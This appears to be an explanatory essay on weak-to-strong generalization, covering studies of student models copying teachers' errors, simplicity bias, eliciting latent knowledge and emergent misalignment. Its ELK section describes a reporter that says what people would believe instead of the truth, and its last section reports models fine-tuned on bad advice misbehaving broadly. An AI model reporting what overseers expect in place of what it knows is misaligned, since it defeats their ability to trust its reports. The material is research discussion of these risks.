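### Similar cases must be treated alike

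A student may be able to reproduce an error but not learn it, because doing so would make it disagree with more of the teacher's other labels. Suppose the student gives the same answer to ten film reviews that are close paraphrases of one another, and the teacher labels eight of them correctly. If the student matched the two wrong labels, it would disagree with the other eight, so it would learn the correct answer. But if the teacher got six of the ten wrong, the student would learn the mistake.

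*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) generalizes this from separate groups to overlapping neighbourhoods. It uses a number $c$ to measure how well the correctly labelled examples are connected to the mislabelled ones. If $c=0.9$, then for any large enough set containing 80% of the correctly labelled examples, more than 72% of the mislabelled examples must have a neighbour in that set. A student that answers correctly on the set and treats neighbours alike must also answer correctly on those mislabelled examples.

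Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error rate within one category, which has to be below one half. For a student that always treats neighbours alike and doesn't disagree with the teacher too often, the error rate in that category is at most

$$\text{disagreement}+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

With $\alpha=20\%$, $c=0.9$ and 20% disagreement, the student is wrong at most 13% of the time. Disagreement raises this limit, whereas it lowered the limit in the previous theorem. The two results are compatible because Charikar's student disagrees with its teacher only where it cannot avoid doing so, while this formula also covers students that disagree for worse reasons, such as poor training.

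To test the theory, Lang and colleagues used a very crude teacher. It labelled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of each review. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs:

| | Teacher's error | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error on reviews with no label |
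|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected the teacher on negative reviews but not on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference, because the measured $c$ was 0.85 for negative reviews and only 0.50 for positive ones. The student also did much better than chance on reviews that the teacher hadn't labelled at all.

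The teacher's errors were all systematic, because its rule always gives the same label to the same review. A student that represented each review only by which words it contained could learn that rule exactly and copy every mistake. But the actual student's representation presumably put reviews with similar meanings close together, so many mislabelled reviews had correctly labelled neighbours. An error that is systematic for one learner can therefore be much like a random error for another.

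This was a small test on one dataset, and the researchers had to generate the neighbours with paraphrasing models. They could only estimate $c$ because finding its exact value would have taken too much computation.

### Errors the student learns late

Some students can copy their teachers' errors without penalty and will eventually learn them, but they learn other things first. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed that this order of learning is enough for a student to beat its teacher, even in very simple networks with no pretraining. The first layer of these networks computes fixed random features of the input, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them. The student is stronger only because it has many more features than the teacher.

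Such a student learns each pattern in the teacher's labels at a different speed. If a pattern has speed $\psi$, the student has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\psi t}$ of it by time $t$.

In the plane, this student can reach any point, including the teacher's. Suppose the target is (1, 0), the teacher is at (0.9, 0.3) with an error of 0.10, and the student starts at (0, 0). If it learns the horizontal pattern at speed 1 and the vertical pattern at speed 0.01, it moves as follows:

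| Training time | Student | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.57, 0.00) | 0.186 |
| 5 | (0.89, 0.01) | 0.011 |
| 50 | (0.90, 0.12) | 0.024 |
| 500 | (0.90, 0.30) | 0.099 |

The student has about a ninth of the teacher's error if training stops at time 5, but it becomes a copy of the teacher if training continues.

The lowest error in this example is close to 0.01, the square of the teacher's 0.10. The square appears because the teacher is as accurate as its limited size allows. If such a teacher has an error of $L$, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, its labels are the target multiplied by $1-L$, plus unrelated patterns. Shrinking the target contributes $L^2$ to the teacher's error, and the unrelated patterns contribute the other $L(1-L)$. A student that learns the shrunken target but none of the unrelated patterns therefore has an error of $L^2$.

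Medvedev and colleagues proved that a student in this setting can't do better than the square of its teacher's error. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, worked out when it can do that well. If the target consists of patterns that the student learns at the same speed, stopping at the right time brings the student's error to the order of the squared teacher error. If the target mixes simple and complex patterns, no single stopping time may suit them all, and the gain can be smaller. (Their calculations use an infinitely wide student and an approximation that closely matches their simulations.)

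Squaring helps much more when the teacher is already good. It turns an error of 0.1 into 0.01, but an error of 0.9 only into 0.81, so a teacher that has learned almost nothing can't produce a good student this way. A weak teacher may be less of a problem in classification. Wu and Sahai analyse a model of classification in which the teacher's labels are close to random guesses, and find that the student can either succeed or end up guessing too, depending on the conditions. A classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary, so a slight lean toward that side may be enough.

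### When more data or more training hurts

Random-feature networks can't learn new features as real networks do, so *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that can. Its artificial images contain noise and two patterns that indicate the category, each of which can be easy or hard. The teacher is a linear network, which can't learn the hard patterns and has to guess when both patterns in an image are hard.

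In the simulation, 40% of images had only easy patterns, 30% had only hard patterns, and 30% had both. The teacher was right about 85% of the time, since it correctly labelled nearly all the images with an easy pattern and half of the rest. The student could learn the hard patterns from the images with both, which the teacher labelled correctly because of their easy patterns. Overall, about three quarters of the images with a hard pattern had the right label.

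What happened next depended on how many labelled images the student had:

- With 75 images, it memorized their noise and did about as well as the teacher on new images.
- With 2,000 images, it again fitted every label, including the wrong ones, but beat the teacher on new images. Researchers call this *benign overfitting*.
- With 20,000 images, it became almost perfect early in training, while still disagreeing with the teacher's wrong labels. Further training then made it worse.

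The late decline probably happens because, as with the mislabelled photographs, the wrong labels have the most effect once the student fits the correct ones, and here they start to undo what it has learned. Oh and colleagues proved that the early success occurs in their setting, but they only observed the decline.

A similar pattern appeared with altered images of handwritten digits. The student was 1.4 percentage points worse than its teacher with 500 images, 2.4 points better with 1,000, and only 0.7 points better with 2,500. Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so this is weaker evidence than the simulation.

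*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a student with neither early stopping nor a size advantage. The teacher and student are linear models of the same size, and each trains until it fits its data exactly. The student can still outperform its teacher if it has enough labels to learn enough of the target, but not so many that it also learns the teacher's noise. With few labels, it can recover only part of what the teacher learned, and under the right conditions that part contains more of the target and less of the noise.

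When the researchers gave the student more features than the teacher, either the number of labels or the number of features could limit what it copied. Whichever was scarcer set the limit, and increasing the other did no harm.

A student can also benefit from a better choice of settings. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a student can improve on its teacher's *scaling law*, the rate at which error falls as the amount of data grows. For example, if four times as much data halves the teacher's error but cuts the student's to a quarter, the student's relative lead will keep growing as data is added.

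They found that this kind of improvement is possible only if the teacher's settings weren't already the best available. If the teacher's main problem is that it reacts too strongly to noise in its own data, a student with a suitable size and weight penalty can always improve the scaling law. It can achieve the best possible rate even when more data doesn't bring the teacher's error down to zero. Some of the gains students make over their teachers may therefore be ones an engineer could have achieved by tuning the teacher properly. That doesn't apply to Oliveira and Paquette's teacher, which is already as accurate as its size allows.

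### Do these models describe language models?

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, so an inability to express errors probably doesn't explain why large language models avoid them. The results fit better with the idea that students learn errors late in training, although the students learned some kinds of error very quickly.

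The simplified models also mostly leave out pretraining or reduce it to a fixed representation. In the random-feature networks, the student learns the target first because it consists of patterns the network learns quickly. A pretrained language model may learn some patterns quickly because it already acquired them in pretraining, and these could include the teacher's mistakes.

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about ordinary fine-tuning. In one experiment, a small model, Falcon 7B, answered questions in the voice of a pirate. It had the right style but often got facts wrong, such as saying that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun* (it was Paul Newman). The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a stronger model that is now old, on these answers. When asked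 for words that rhyme with "instruct", the fine-tuned model said in pirate language that it would provide some, but gave none. The original GPT-3.5 could answer easily.

In their mathematical version, fine-tuning produces a compromise between the student's original behaviour, which has the wrong style, and the teacher's, which has the wrong content. No such compromise removes both errors. This corresponds to the teacher at (1.3, 0), whose error the student can express. The result assumes a particular kind of teacher error, so it doesn't prove that fine-tuning must fail in general.

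Their alternative was to put some of the weak teacher's answers in GPT-3.5's prompt as examples and have it answer the remaining training questions. GPT-3.5 copied the pirate style from the examples but named Paul Newman. The researchers could then fine-tune it on these better answers. This works if the student can tell which features of the examples are intended. If the examples suggested that pirates are always wrong about films, the student might copy the errors too.

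Evidence from language models also suggests that too many labels can be harmful. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study by Busbridge and others, who found that adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher. The simplified models show the same general pattern, but an engineer can't use them to work out how many labels are too many for a particular language model.

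### Would the effect survive a larger gap?

Demski expects the student's advantage to disappear as the gap between teacher and student grows and the teacher supplies more data. A sufficiently strong student could model the teacher itself, including its mistakes. People often learn to give the answer a teacher wants to hear, even when they aren't much more capable than the teacher. And if a student's pretraining text includes a lot of writing by weak models, it may already be able to imitate them.

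Late learning, the limits on useful labels and Busbridge's results all suggest that a student given more of its teacher's data will eventually copy the teacher's errors. The evidence that a larger gap between student and teacher also leads to copying is mixed, since Burns and colleagues' results for chess fit this prediction better than their results for language tasks. Demski accepts that how quickly the student's resistance to copying errors breaks down is an empirical question.

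Demski also argues that there is a limit to how well the student can do. If the labels mainly draw out what the student learned in pretraining, it shouldn't do much better than the best examples in its pretraining data, which in many fields means the best human work. To go further, it would have to rely on biases from the network's design instead of from human examples. That may be possible, since language models can give useful answers to questions nobody has asked before, but the usual explanation of weak-to-strong generalization gives no particular reason to expect it.

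Demski proposes treating the teacher's labels as weaker evidence than real observations. A Bayesian learner gives anything it observes a probability of 1 and rules out everything inconsistent with it. With *virtual evidence*, the learner only shifts the odds. For example, doubling the odds from 2:1 to 4:1 raises the probability from 67% to 80%. The shift could be larger for labels that are more likely to be right.

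This slows imitation but doesn't prevent it, because many small shifts add up. Demski therefore also limits the teacher's total influence, so that each new label counts for less and the sum stays finite.

Suppose a student starts out favouring the intended rule over an exact copy of the teacher by 1,000 to 1, and each mistaken label, at full weight, shifts the odds towards copying by a factor of 9. After four mistakes, the student favours copying. If every mistake counts for a tenth as much, the switch to copying takes 32 mistakes. But if the first mistake has a weight of 1, the next a half, the next a quarter and so on, the weights never add up to more than 2. The odds then shift by a factor of at most $9^2=81$ in total, so the student always favours the intended rule by at least 12 to 1.

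Early stopping is a crude version of the same idea, because it also limits how far the teacher's labels can move the student. Both methods limit the influence of correct and incorrect labels alike, so they can preserve bad initial beliefs as well as good ones. If the student had initially favoured a wrong rule by 1,000 to 1, equally strong evidence from correct labels, with the same weights, could never have reversed that preference. An engineer would have to decide in advance how much the teacher's evidence should count relative to the student's existing beliefs.

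Demski says the formal details are rushed and doesn't specify how to measure a label's influence on a real network. The proposal also doesn't improve the prospects of exceeding the best human performance or handling unfamiliar kinds of data.

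## Do the biases of trained models favour what is true or only what is simple?

Limiting a teacher's influence, as Demski suggests, protects whichever rule the student favoured at the start, so it helps only if the student already favours the truth. A student trained on someone's answers could learn to give the true answer or the answer that this teacher would give. If the teacher is right about every training question, both rules fit the labels perfectly, so the labels can't show which one the student has learned.

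*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery and predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan. To predict the video, it has to work out what will happen in the room, including whether a thief will tamper with the camera. The owners train another part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

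The reporter could become a *direct translator*, which puts the system's information about the diamond into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers throughout training. They differ only when something happens that people can't detect. For example, if a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

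### When the teacher makes mistakes

Real teachers are sometimes wrong, which can break the tie. Suppose two teachers each answer ten questions about whether a city is its country's capital, and each gets three wrong. One makes random mistakes, while the other believes that the capital is always the largest city.

| City | True answer | Teacher with random errors | Teacher who goes by size |
|---|---|---|---|
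| Paris | yes | yes | yes |
| Tokyo | yes | **no** | yes |
| Cairo | yes | yes | yes |
| Lima | yes | yes | yes |
| Lyon | no | no | no |
| Osaka | no | no | no |
| Alexandria | no | **yes** | no |
| Toronto | no | no | **yes** |
| Istanbul | no | **yes** | **yes** |
| Ottawa | yes | yes | **no** |

The true answers match seven of the ten labels from either teacher. The rule "say yes to the largest city" matches only six of the labels from the teacher who makes random errors, but it matches all ten from the teacher who goes by size.

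The true answer is still the best guess about what the teacher with random errors will say on a new question, but a student can predict the other teacher better by learning the rule about size.

A student could still favour the true rule if that rule were simple enough. We can measure a rule's length in *bits*, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to write it down. A student that uses the true rule must also mark which labels are exceptions, which takes about 0.88 bits per label when 30% of labels are wrong. To give the shorter description overall, the true rule therefore has to be about 9 bits shorter than the mistaken one for ten labels, and about 880 bits shorter for 1,000. With enough labels, a systematic error will outweigh any fixed preference for truth, which fits the expectation of Burns and his co-workers that a student with unlimited data would imitate its teacher perfectly.

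Christiano and colleagues agree that any systematic error gives the human simulator an advantage, but they expect errors in the labels to be easier to handle than a bias in the student. They suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and training an AI critic to point out how that person might be mistaken. Engineers could also look for the few labels that would switch the student from one rule to the other, then recheck or discard them. If a student needs only 10,000 labels to learn to answer honestly, an error rate well below one in 10,000 may do no harm.

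All of this assumes that the student would favour the truth if the labels were right.

### Which rule is simpler?

A direct translator needs a kind of dictionary that connects human concepts to the AI system's own, while a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about what they see. If the system represents the world in roughly human terms, the dictionary is short and the direct translator is the simpler of the two.

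The dictionary gets longer as the system's concepts differ more from ours, while the length of the human simulator depends only on people. Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, to show how this can reverse the result. They imagine people who live in the grid and can see only how many cells are on in each block of a million. These people have words for common objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. An AI system that tracks every cell can translate such a word only by specifying the exact pattern of cells. An object with ten times as many cells needs an entry about ten times as long, but the people's theory of how it behaves hardly grows. Once the objects are large enough, simulating the people is simpler than translating for them.

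Imitation may be even easier to learn in a language model, because a reporter can reuse whatever model of people the system already has, and pretraining consists of predicting what people write. Christiano and colleagues regard this reuse as a secondary problem, because a human simulator can be the simpler rule even without it. But it seems the more pressing problem for today's models, whose concepts come largely from human text.

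They also considered preferences other than simplicity, such as a preference for speed. A direct translator ought to be faster, since it can look up a conclusion the system has already reached, while a human simulator has to reason from the video to its own conclusion. But looking things up in a large enough system could take longer than simulating a person.

Another idea is to favour reporters that can answer before the system has finished predicting the video. This can fail if a thief disables the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the system has predicted that the camera will be disabled, it may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter favoured for answering early could learn to report that belief instead of what happens to the diamond.

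The Alignment Research Center set out its approach in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and later held a competition for better ideas. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. According to the center's *ELK prize results*, a human simulator could earn this reward by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find believable.

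These counterexamples show that a preference could fail, but not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible system that defeats it, because they want methods that still work when AI systems become much more capable. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%.

### Why truth might be easy to learn

Pretraining may reward a language model for separating true statements from false ones. People who know that Ottawa is Canada's capital also tend to be right about where parliament sits and where ambassadors live, so this one fact helps predict many sentences. Someone who thinks the capital is Toronto will write a few sentences that fit this belief, but other people's mistakes will be about other things. Because true statements fit together better than scattered mistakes do, tracking which statements are true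 could help a model predict text.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews evidence that language models represent the truth internally even when their answers are unreliable. In one of the studies it covers, Marks and Tegmark found that a simple linear rule could separate a model's representations of true and false statements.

The argument is weaker for mistakes that many people share. If a misconception appears in thousands of documents, along with what people infer from it, a model may learn it just as it would learn a fact.

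The search for consistent labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* relies on distinctions that a model has already learned. The researchers gave each set of labels the score

$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all other labelled examples})-\text{number of contradictions}.$$

The first part is high if the model can predict each label $y_i$ from the others. The second part counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

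Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search begins with about eight random labels. It then picks one example at a time, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it can recover from a bad start.

The researchers used these labels to train Llama 3 models, which are now old, and compared the results with training on labels from other sources:

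| Task | Labels chosen for consistency | GPT-4o's labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77% | 75% | 78% (correct labels) |
| Judging claims about common misconceptions | 91% | 82% | 92% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot replies | 68% | 65% | 66% (ordinary human labels) |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80% | 77% | 81% (correct labels) |

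People got only 60% right on the blog posts, so in this task the model could exceed a human teacher by ignoring human labels.

The questions about common misconceptions are the best test of whether the search finds the truth or imitates people, because a search that settled on the popular answer should have done badly on them. The models may have seen these questions and their answers in pretraining, which the researchers couldn't check. The researchers also trained a chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4, using data that could not have been in its pretraining. It did about as well overall as one trained with human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

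To test whether the models were just good at ignoring wrong labels, the researchers showed them examples with other sets of labels, which were equally accurate but had their errors in random places. The models did substantially worse with these. The errors in the consistent labels were presumably ones that the model would have made anyway, so repeating them taught it nothing new, whereas a weaker teacher's systematic errors can teach a model new mistakes. This may explain why Burns's students, unlike these models, coped better with random errors than with their teachers' real ones.

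Consistency alone was not always enough to make the labels correct, because labels are easiest to predict when they are all the same. Without the check for contradictions, the search almost always made all the labels the same when comparing chatbot replies, though it rarely did so with the misconceptions.

The researchers also designed a task that their method couldn't do. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. When they used the method to pick the better poem, it did no better than guessing. This isn't surprising, because nothing in the task could have revealed the preference. The method can only find a distinction that is already prominent in the model, which may not be the one somebody wants. The methods that Canavan and her co-workers tested went wrong for a similar reason when they sorted political statements by leaning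 instead of accuracy.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why consistent labels are often correct. If we use a pretrained model to compress a set of answers, the answers to which it assigns a higher probability take fewer bits. An answer with probability 1/8 takes three bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The most coherent set of answers is then also the simplest, as measured by the model. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available measure of simplicity because it has learned from the largest sample of data.

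On this account, a preference for simple answers favours the truth wherever pretraining has made the truth simple to express. But the pretraining data consists mostly of things people wrote, so an error that people repeat often enough can become simple to express too.

### When the easy feature is the wrong one

A network without pretraining starts with no concept of truth. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling swans from bears. Colour is easy to learn and works for nearly everything except polar bears. Shape would work for polar bears too, but it is harder to learn.

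To find out which kind of feature networks rely on, the researchers made pictures with a handwritten digit above a photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the picture. The networks reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs between pictures hardly changed their answers, but shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The networks had learned to use only the digits, although a network trained on the photographs alone could classify 95% of them correctly.

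The easy feature in that experiment was a perfect guide, but in another experiment it was not. The researchers created data in which a simple straight-line rule was right 95% of the time and several more complicated features were always right. Networks of six different sizes all relied on the simple rule and got about 95%. Networks trained on data without the simple feature learned the complicated ones and got everything right. Combining several networks didn't solve the problem, because they all relied on the same feature.

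This suggests that a student could make mistakes its teacher doesn't. If "largest city" is much easier to learn than "capital", a network might learn to name a country's largest city even if its teacher always correctly gives Ottawa as the capital of Canada.

Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect is this extreme outside the data they constructed. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier researchers used partly artificial data because they had no general definition of a feature. Morwani and colleagues supply a definition and find the same bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

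It's also hard to say which features are easy for a pretrained language model. Which cities are capitals is hard to learn from scratch, but such a model may retrieve it more easily than the cities' relative sizes. The experiments do suggest that a model can keep an easy rule despite a few counterexamples, since the straight-line rule already failed on one example in 20.

### What a student repeats and what it knows

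In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) taught models systematic errors to see what would happen to their knowledge. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of questions. The models were trained to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a mistaken rule if it mentioned Bob. Under Bob's rules, for example, the largest city in a region is its capital, and a sum is correct if its first digit is one too high.

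Mallen and colleagues then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict the answer from a model's internal activity. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so 50% is chance. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers scored 53%, and probes trained and tested on Alice's questions scored 87%. The best kind of probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 79% on Bob's hard ones, recovering about three quarters of the difference between those two scores. Training on all of Alice's questions recovered up to 89% of the difference.

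So a model can repeat a mistake while still representing the correct answer. The probes predicted the correct answer best in the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes predicted Bob's answer instead, as we might expect if the model first computes the correct answer and then converts it into Bob's.

In a few cases, the models didn't learn the mistake well in the first place. Mallen and colleagues report that Bob's rule about capitals was hard to teach, and they compare this to weak-to-strong generalization. The mistaken rule matched every label the models saw for Bob, as it does in the table of cities, and yet they partly resisted it. (Bob's and Alice's answers must also agree about many cities, so it's hard to tell how much of the models' accuracy came from resistance.)

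These models had to keep track of the truth to answer correctly when Alice appeared. A student trained only on Bob's answers would not need to, although its earlier knowledge might survive fine-tuning. The probes also needed Alice's correct answers to learn from. Two methods that look for truth without labels recovered 54% of the difference when fitted only to Alice's easy questions, but just 15% and 36% when fitted to all the data, including Bob's questions. Someone therefore has to know at least some cases where the model's answers are trustworthy.

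Later work has recovered other kinds of hidden knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They could uncover the word either by questioning the model or by examining its internal activity. They describe this as a proof of concept, and a single word is much easier to look for than everything a model knows about a subject.

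### Telling aims from errors

Canada's capital is Ottawa whatever the teacher believes. But a learner often needs to know what the teacher was trying to do, and the main evidence for that is what the teacher did.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a preference for simple explanations can't settle this. They describe a person as a pair, a set of aims $R$ and a way of pursuing them $p$, which together produce the person's behaviour $\pi$:

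$$p(R)=\pi.$$

An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out the other two. Suppose that a chess player who usually plays well leaves a queen undefended. Several explanations fit every move of the game:

| The player's aim | How the player pursues it |
|---|---|
| To win | Fairly well, with occasional blunders |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By making these moves regardless |
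| To lose | By choosing moves that work against losing, with occasional slips |

Most of us would choose the explanation in the top row. To see whether it is also the simplest, Armstrong and Mindermann measure each explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to produce the moves, so it can't be much shorter than a plain description of them. The two middle explanations add only a short instruction to that description, so they are close to the minimum length.

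The explanation in the top row has to be longer because it must specify how the player goes wrong, and human biases are detailed. For instance, showing people an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation in the bottom row is about as long as the one in the top row, since it only reverses both the aim and the way of pursuing it. A preference for simple explanations therefore can't even distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

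More observation wouldn't help. The argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

We can describe Simon's parents in the same way. They may have been aiming at the standard handshape for vehicles and usually missing it, or the flat hand may have been their own sign for a vehicle, which they usually got right. Both accounts fit their signing, and the shortest description of it might not mention an aim.

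The argument has some gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with ready-made terms for human aims and common mistakes, the ordinary explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they have no precise definition of a reasonable one. Their claim that the ordinary explanation is longer is also a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments.

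People often judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to fail. They hope that a small number of these would let a machine learn the rest from behaviour. Perkins and Hunter's successful learner similarly assumed that speakers follow a strict grammar with some noise added, while the learner that merged "ga" and "o" had only a preference for consistency.

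A pretrained language model may be in a better position than the observer in the theorem, because people write a great deal about what they meant to do and where they went wrong. Pretraining on this writing could act like a language with built-in terms for aims and errors. But learning from it still requires the normative assumption that people usually mean what they write.

### Faults that spread

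A preference for simple rules can also lead a learner to extend a teacher's fault to subjects where the teacher made no mistakes. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on examples of bad medical advice. "Give bad medical advice" fits the examples, but so does "give bad advice", which is shorter because it leaves out the subject.

Models sometimes generalize in this way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on a much wider range of questions. According to the paper, Turner, Soligo and their co-workers found the effect in models of different families and sizes. It appeared even when training changed the network only through a *rank-1 adapter*, a very small addition to its weights. That such a small change is enough suggests that the model already had some general distinction between good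 and bad behaviour, which training could act on.

If the narrow rule were as easy to learn as the broad one, a different way of training might produce it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules on one narrow dataset, looking for a model that learned the narrow task at least as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. This fits the idea that the broad rule is easier to learn, though trying a limited number of schedules can't rule out a narrow solution.

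They also found that the fault spread unevenly. They could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. How far a fault spreads therefore seems to depend partly on how the model already represents different questions.

Simon used his parents' wrong handshape more often than they did but, as far as the researchers reported, only for the same kind of object. These models extend a fault to contexts much less similar to the one where they learned it.

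Other experiments suggest that the effect is less stable than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow training did cause broad misbehaviour, and that differences in the length of the training answers largely explained why a few good examples then seemed to cure it almost at once. When the researchers made the lengths comparable without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly switch the model between good and bad behaviour. Answer length, a surface feature, had strongly affected what the model learned, much as question length did in Burns's experiments with artificial errors.

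The spread is also difficult to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured amount of misbehaviour changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or cut-off. The usual measure also fails to separate misbehaviour from a general loss of ability. A model damaged by fine-tuning might give bad answers about many subjects without having learned any rule to do so.
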